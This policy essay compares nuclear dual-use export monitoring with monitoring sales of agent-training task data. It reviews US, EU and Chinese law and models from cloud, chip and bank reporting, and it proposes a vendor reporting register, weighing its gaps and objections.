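Agent task data is in some ways better evidence than the goods nuclear monitors work with. A metal flange can go into a pump or a centrifuge, and Malaysia's specialists could not tell which from a photograph. A machine shop can make such a part from a drawing without knowing its purpose. A task specification, however, describes in words what a model must do, and the vendor has to understand it to write a grader.

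There are also fewer specialist data vendors than workshops that can cut aluminium, and a developer has to keep buying from them as the old tasks become too easy for its model, whereas SCOPE's contract was a single order. Nuclear suppliers had no common dual-use list until the early 1990s, so the lack of any monitoring system for data today is not a serious objection either. The IAEA uses trade records mainly to decide where to ask questions, so a data monitor would not need purchases to prove guilt.

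The comparison is much weaker for goods that have to move through ports and be manufactured one by one.

| Feature | Nuclear dual-use goods | Agent task data |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity of suppliers | Few for the hardest parts, many for simple ones | Few large vendors, but many small ones |
| Physical shipment | Containers that customs can open | A download |
| Copying | The maker needs material and machine time for every part | Free |
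| Delivery time | Years for Libya's order | Often within a few months |
| Substitutes | A buyer can make parts at home, but needs special machines and materials | Public collections, generated tasks and a developer's own staff |
| Recognizing a suspicious order | Hard for a machine shop, easier for a specialist | The vendor understands the task but often not its use |

The greatest difference between nuclear equipment and environments is that environments can be copied. Khan's network also sold designs, which anyone could copy. Libya said it received nuclear weapon drawings in late 2001 or early 2002, and it later handed them to inspectors in two plastic shopping bags. Albright and Hinderstein write that suspicions remained that the network had routinely offered the same designs to other customers. Investigators could not count the copies of a drawing the way they could count containers on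 a ship. A developer could likewise get a copy of an environment from a thief or a sister company without placing an order, and if a monitor seized a copy, the developer would still have its own.

An incomplete delivery would also help a developer more than it helped Libya. Libya's thousands of other parts could not enrich any uranium without rotor tubes, whereas a developer that receives only half the tasks it ordered can train on that half. A monitor who stopped some purchases would therefore slow the training and perhaps narrow the agent's skills, but might not prevent the training.

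Slow detection would also be a bigger problem for AI training than for nuclear programs. Detection after six years was soon enough in Libya because centrifuges take so long to make and assemble. The delays in the Chinese case suggest that a developer could finish training an agent before a monitor heard of the purchases.

The small number of vendors helps monitoring less than it might seem to, because a software company already employs people who can build an environment. Pakistan, by contrast, turned to Europe because its own industry was too weak, and its bomb programme might have stalled for years without foreign suppliers. The nuclear comparison therefore holds mainly for projects that need experts from many professions.

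### What a data monitor could borrow

Supplier reporting looks like the most useful practice to copy. Suppliers would report refused and abandoned enquiries as well as sales, because buyers reveal a good deal while shopping. For example, a vendor that turned Tencent down in Seoul could still have reported the list of data Tencent wanted. Such reports would also reach a monitor before any training began.

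Nuclear experience suggests that a data vendor should look for, and could report, a buyer who won't say what the data is for, an end user with no obvious need for it, or a last-minute change in who receives it. The SCOPE case is a reason not to expect too much from staff who have only the customer's explanation. Tinner's talk of trade secrets was convincing because honest customers say the same. The vendor would recognize an order for data on unsupervised office work more easily than SCOPE recognized a centrifuge part, but would often not know how the buyer meant to use the data.

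Suppliers also need a reason to report. Tarvainen writes that exporters who break the rules risk fines of up to $100 million, loss of export privileges and blacklisting. Data vendors face no comparable penalty for selling to a developer of undeclared agents, and they could lose a customer by reporting the sale.

Shared notices of refusals could have helped when Scale AI turned down ByteDance. Under a "no undercut" policy, the next vendor would have had to learn why Scale refused before making its own sale. The notice would also have shown a monitor what ByteDance wanted, although ByteDance could still have written the tasks itself.

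Control lists would work less well for environments. A government can define a metal tube by its strength and diameter, but a list of environments would have to include copies of spreadsheets and email programs that thousands of lawful developers use. A developer could also rewrite a listed environment to fall outside the description. Catch-all controls are a better model because they depend on who the buyer is and what the buyer seems to be doing.

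Customs statistics would be almost useless, since a download does not pass through a port and no customs code identifies an order for practice tasks. The IAEA's method of comparing records from two sides could still work. A monitor could check a vendor's reported sales against a developer's declared purchases and ask about any transaction that appeared in only one of them.

A declared channel would make those comparisons much more informative. Without one, a monitor who finds an order for office tasks must work out whether the developer is training a tool or an agent. If developers had to declare all such orders, an undeclared order would be a breach either way. Most lawful developers would presumably comply, so concealment would become better evidence than the order itself. Concealment still would not be conclusive, because some companies would misunderstand the rule or hide purchases for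 other reasons, as some of Iran's suppliers and buyers may have done.

The Iran agreement's procurement channel would be too slow for this market. If Anthropic signed one contract every quarter with each of 12 environment firms, it alone would make 48 declarations a year, nearly as many as the Iran channel handled in nine years. A 50-day wait for approval would last more than half a quarter. Prompt notification without prior approval would be more practical, and the Iran agreement already allowed this for some reactor equipment. The law would also have to specify whether the vendor, the developer or both must report.

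Iran could make its own centrifuges, so the agreement supplemented the channel with IAEA monitoring of centrifuge and rotor production. Iran later stopped cooperating with that monitoring, and Frazier reports that the agency then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made. A declared channel for training data that covered only purchases would similarly miss the tasks that a developer's own staff and software produce. Inspectors would need access to those tasks and to the records of what the developer's models train on.

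## Could the law make vendors identify their customers and report what the data is for?

No American or European law in force in December 2026 gives a regulator a list of who buys agent task data. Several laws come close, but legislators wrote them to deal with other subjects, such as chips, privacy and copyright. A new law could require vendors to report their sales, and the rules for cloud providers, chipmakers and banks could serve as models. It would work much better against developers that buy from outside vendors than against those that build all their own environments and data.

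### What the law requires now

US export controls cover software as well as machines. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, counts sending software abroad as an export, but generally not letting foreigners use it on an American server. Exporting a spreadsheet program requires no licence for most buyers, but it can require one for a company on BIS's Entity List of restricted buyers. BIS added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to the list in January 2025. A vendor that sent Z.ai an unpublished environment as a file might therefore have to tell BIS about the sale, while one that let Z.ai log in to the same environment on an American server might not. Ordinary sales between American companies are not exports.

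The Justice Department's Data Security Program, written by April 2025, restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China and some other countries. Dagher points out that it expressly excludes "data that does not relate to an individual", so it does not cover most tasks, graders and environments.

The EU's AI Act requires developers who put general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of their training data. The official template covers post-training, but a developer can describe privately obtained datasets in general terms without naming the vendor. The EU's AI Office can also ask for documents on where the data came from. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. xAI sued to block that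 law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. California's law on frontier developers covers safety plans and incidents, not purchases.

Both requirements to publish training-data summaries have the same two gaps. A developer could argue that an environment is software, not a dataset, and a developer that keeps an agent secret and uses it only internally never has to publish a summary.

### McCaul's demand and the Chinese reply

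In August 2026 Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, told the New York Post that vendors with US government contracts should not also help "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI". The quoted words are narrower than King's description of them as a demand that vendors stop working for China. A vendor could satisfy them by dropping Tencent, which the Pentagon designated in January 2025, and keeping any Chinese client it had not designated.

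The threat also works only on vendors with government contracts to lose. *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha, mentions such contracts for Surge and Mercor but not for AfterQuery, which seems to earn more from China than Mercor does. A vendor could also comply without disclosing its remaining clients.

No bill on data vendors appears to have followed McCaul's interview by early December. In August, before the interview, two senators had introduced four bills on Chinese technology. One would require an annual assessment of China's chips, data centres, models and research, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026), but the listed subjects do not include training data. Another proposal, made five days before the interview appeared, would restrict services as well as goods to Chinese security agencies, according to The Straits Times'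 *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). A rule for data vendors would also have to cover services, but it would need to reach companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, which are not security agencies.

The Chinese government does not seem to have answered McCaul directly. Guancha quotes only its general position that AI should not slide into confrontation. The fullest reply came from a state newspaper, Global Times, whose *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) argues that American firms are good at expert data and Chinese firms at cheap basic labelling, so separating them would raise costs for both. It adds that restrictions make China more determined to supply itself, which is plausible, since Chinese officials were already promoting expert labelling for RL. The commentary defends open trade, but according to a report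 cited by Dagher, China's commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers of their own key training data abroad.

### Lessons from cloud providers, chips and banks

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024), the proposal also covered resellers and required reports on foreign customers training large AI models that could help hackers. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* notes that the identification duties would have varied with a provider's size, products and risks. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, still called these duties potentially burdensome. It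 also called the definition of cloud services "expansive" because it included services that only look up website addresses.

The proposal seems never to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, still listed it as unfinished, based on a copy from March 2025. In 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, called restrictions on using advanced chips through the cloud "non-existent".

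The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced such a restriction in November 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will supply a lot of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, and that an operator who later takes on such customers may need a licence then.

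The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. Mercor's experiment may have used 160 chips, which would have been far below the threshold if they were H100s. The rule also does not require anyone to report whether a customer is training a tool or an agent. Its ownership checks and treatment of later changes would be more useful to copy than its threshold.

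Banks have the longest experience of reporting on customers. American financial firms file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, and most of them probably lead to no investigation. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10 percent of such reports. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4 percent of its reports. The banks had an interest in showing that the work was wasted, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. Still, a bank risks a fine for failing to report a suspicious customer and loses little by reporting an innocent one, so it has good reason to report too much.

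American banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not anything looks wrong. A similar rule would suit data vendors better, because they often can't tell what a buyer intends. Clients would also have little reason to blame a vendor for filing a report that every vendor had to file. The Cloud Security Act, a bill described in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. Voluntary reporting is weaker, because a small environment builder that reported a client could lose half its revenue.

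### Designing a duty to report

Dagher wants vendors to vet their customers and would make them liable for ignoring obvious warning signs. He would do this through a new executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which the government already uses to restrict sales of personal data. IEEPA covers only transactions with a foreign interest, so Congress would have to create any general duty to report sales between American companies.

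The reporting duty should apply to anyone paid to supply environments, tasks, graders or trajectories for AI training or testing, or the expert labour to make them. A list of known vendors would miss software companies, app owners and firms that sell the archives of failed start-ups. Developers should declare the same purchases separately, so that a regulator can compare the two sets of records. Dagher would exempt environments and datasets available to the general public, partly to avoid conflict with free-speech law. A monitor would lose little information through this exemption, because downloads of public collections reveal almost nothing about the user.

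A reporting threshold of $1 million per contract would be too high. The 1,928 tasks in Mercor's experiment would cost about $386,000 at $200 each, so a developer could buy the whole set without triggering a report. If vendors had to report any buyer that spent more than $100,000 with them in a year, the developer would have to split the order among at least four vendors to avoid a report, or 39 if the tasks cost $2,000 each. Price alone is a poor measure because experts on Chinese platforms might write the same number of tasks for as little as $28,000. Vendors should therefore also report any order of more than, say, 500 tasks, whatever it costs. The developer's own declaration should cover all its purchases, including small ones.

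The reporting form needs enough detail to distinguish an unusual order from an ordinary one, but it need not include the tasks themselves.

| Field | What the regulator could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| End client and its owners | Which developer to question | A front company can lie |
| Task type, fields of work and number of tasks | Whether the order suits a general or a narrow system | A buyer can split the order |
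| Steps and human hours per task | How long the model must work | The number of steps depends on the interface |
| Commands allowed and human approvals | Whether the model can act alone | The developer can change the settings later |
| Stated use: training, testing or both | A claim that inspectors can check | The vendor may not know |
| Exclusivity and resale rights | Who else may hold a copy | Copying leaves no shipment |

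The vendor should keep the full specification and sample tasks, and file a digital fingerprint of them (a short code that changes if anyone alters the files) so that an inspector could later check that the vendor had not rewritten the specification. A developer that bought an environment for testing and then used it for training would have to amend its declaration, much as a data centre may need a licence when it takes on new customers.

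A national AI regulator would be a better choice to hold the register than BIS, whose work concerns foreign trade, or an agency that buys AI systems itself. Its staff could probably read every report. If 35 builders each have one to three customers and sign contracts quarterly, they would file 140 to 420 reports a year. Five large vendors with 50 reportable projects each, also renewed quarterly, would add 1,000. The project numbers are guesses, but the total would have to be thousands of times larger to match what banks file. A treaty body could question national regulators without holding copies of their registers.

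To protect trade secrets, the law should exempt the reports from public-records requests, and officials who disclose them should face criminal penalties, as federal officials already do for disclosing many business secrets. Developers should not have access to each other's entries. Most of the detail would stay with the vendors, so someone who broke into the register would learn, for example, that a developer had ordered 2,000 accounting tasks, but would not get the tasks themselves.

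**How the duty passes to subcontractors.** Each reported order should have a number, which the main vendor must put in every subcontract. A subcontractor would report the number, how many items it received and who paid, without having to know the developer's name. Workers should see the number too, so that they could give it to the regulator, who could look up the developer. If each firm passed the number on 95 percent of the time, it would reach a worker three handovers from the main vendor about 86 percent of the time.

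Resellers would file a new report for each sale and cite the original dataset's number. This would cover off-the-shelf tasks that experts wrote before there was a buyer. A customer who refused to name the end client could have to rebut a presumption that the order was for agent training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), as later amended, applies a similar presumption to chip factories, which must treat certain advanced chips as restricted unless they can show otherwise.

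### Four buyers

An honest developer's declarations should match its suppliers' reports, and mismatches will usually come from clerical errors or late deliveries. The regulator could still use the reports to learn what lawful orders look like, which nobody has yet measured.

The second developer buys through a reseller. The House committee describes how an intermediary got past the checks on chip orders. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million components for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own products and then diverted them to Huawei, which is under US export restrictions. A reseller could fool a data vendor in the same way. But if the reseller has to report its onward sales, it must either name the developer or lie to the regulator.

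Vendors could easily spot some lies. In an alleged chip-smuggling scheme that the committee describes, payments came from companies other than the stated end users. A data vendor could likewise check whether the payer is the stated end user, and could ask why a small consultancy needed 2,000 tasks in law and medicine. But a well-prepared front company could hire a few engineers and publish a modest product, and the vendor might have no good reason to doubt it. Dagher notes that people who report IEEPA violations can receive bounties of 10 to 30 percent. A similar reward under a domestic law might persuade one of the front company's employees to report it.

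The third developer is American and buys abroad. It would still have to declare the purchase, but if it doesn't, no American vendor will have reported the sale. The foreign market is already large enough to supply such a developer. The advocacy group ARI (2025) reports that Indian companies are well placed to supply high-quality specialist datasets, and Palazzolo has described how the Australian vendor Appen serves Chinese developers. BIS can apply its rules to chips in a Malaysian data centre because the chips are American, but a task that an accountant in Bangalore writes for an Indian firm may contain nothing American.

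Bank records could fill part of the gap. American banks already have to pass on the names of payer and payee for transfers of $3,000 or more, which covers almost any contract with a foreign vendor. In 2020 the US Treasury's financial-crimes office, FinCEN, proposed lowering this threshold to $250 for international payments, but it withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The lower threshold would have mattered mainly for a developer that paid foreign experts individually. Bank records don't describe the data, so for larger contracts a reciprocal agreement with India, Australia and other countries that have vendors would be more useful.

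The fourth developer builds everything in-house, so there is no sale to report. A law could require developers to declare the tasks that their own staff and software produce, but a developer hiding an agent would leave them out, and no vendor's report would reveal the omission. The law could also require reports from companies that rent out virtual computers for training, but a developer with its own machines would not need to rent any. If reporting led many developers with hidden agents to build everything in-house, a clean record in the register would become weaker evidence each year that a developer was not training an undeclared agent.

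### Objections to a register

Small vendors would have to spend some staff time on reporting. If a builder with three customers filed 12 reports a year and each took four hours, it would spend 48 hours a year on them. That is a little over one working week, which is manageable for a company with contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Liability is a more serious worry, because a firm of 15 people can't investigate a foreign customer's ownership as a bank would. The law should protect a small vendor from punishment if it followed a standard checklist and reported what the customer told it, and the regulator could investigate unfamiliar owners itself.

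Vendors might also move abroad. ARI gives the example of Sapien, a firm with headquarters in San Francisco and many of its workers in China, where the government often offers data companies cheap loans and office space. A firm already spread across countries could move its contracts fairly easily. But an American developer would have to declare its purchases wherever the vendor was, so the move would help only customers who wanted to hide their purchases. Vendors abroad might compete for their business by promising discretion. A duty in one country would therefore work best in fields where experts are hard to find elsewhere, such as American tax law.

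The most difficult objection is that a register would show the government roughly what each developer's models could not yet do, information that Scale AI's customers may have wanted to keep from Meta. Officials could leak it or use it to favour a company that the government liked. Using broad categories, logging access and legally barring any other use of the register would reduce the danger, but developers would still have to trust the government to obey its own rules.

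That would be hard to justify if the register were only a general survey of the AI industry. It would be easier to justify under a ban on autonomous agents, because the regulator would need to inspect training records anyway, and these reveal far more about a developer's research than a list of its orders does. Legislators could also make the duty expire with the ban and require the regulator to delete old entries after a few years.
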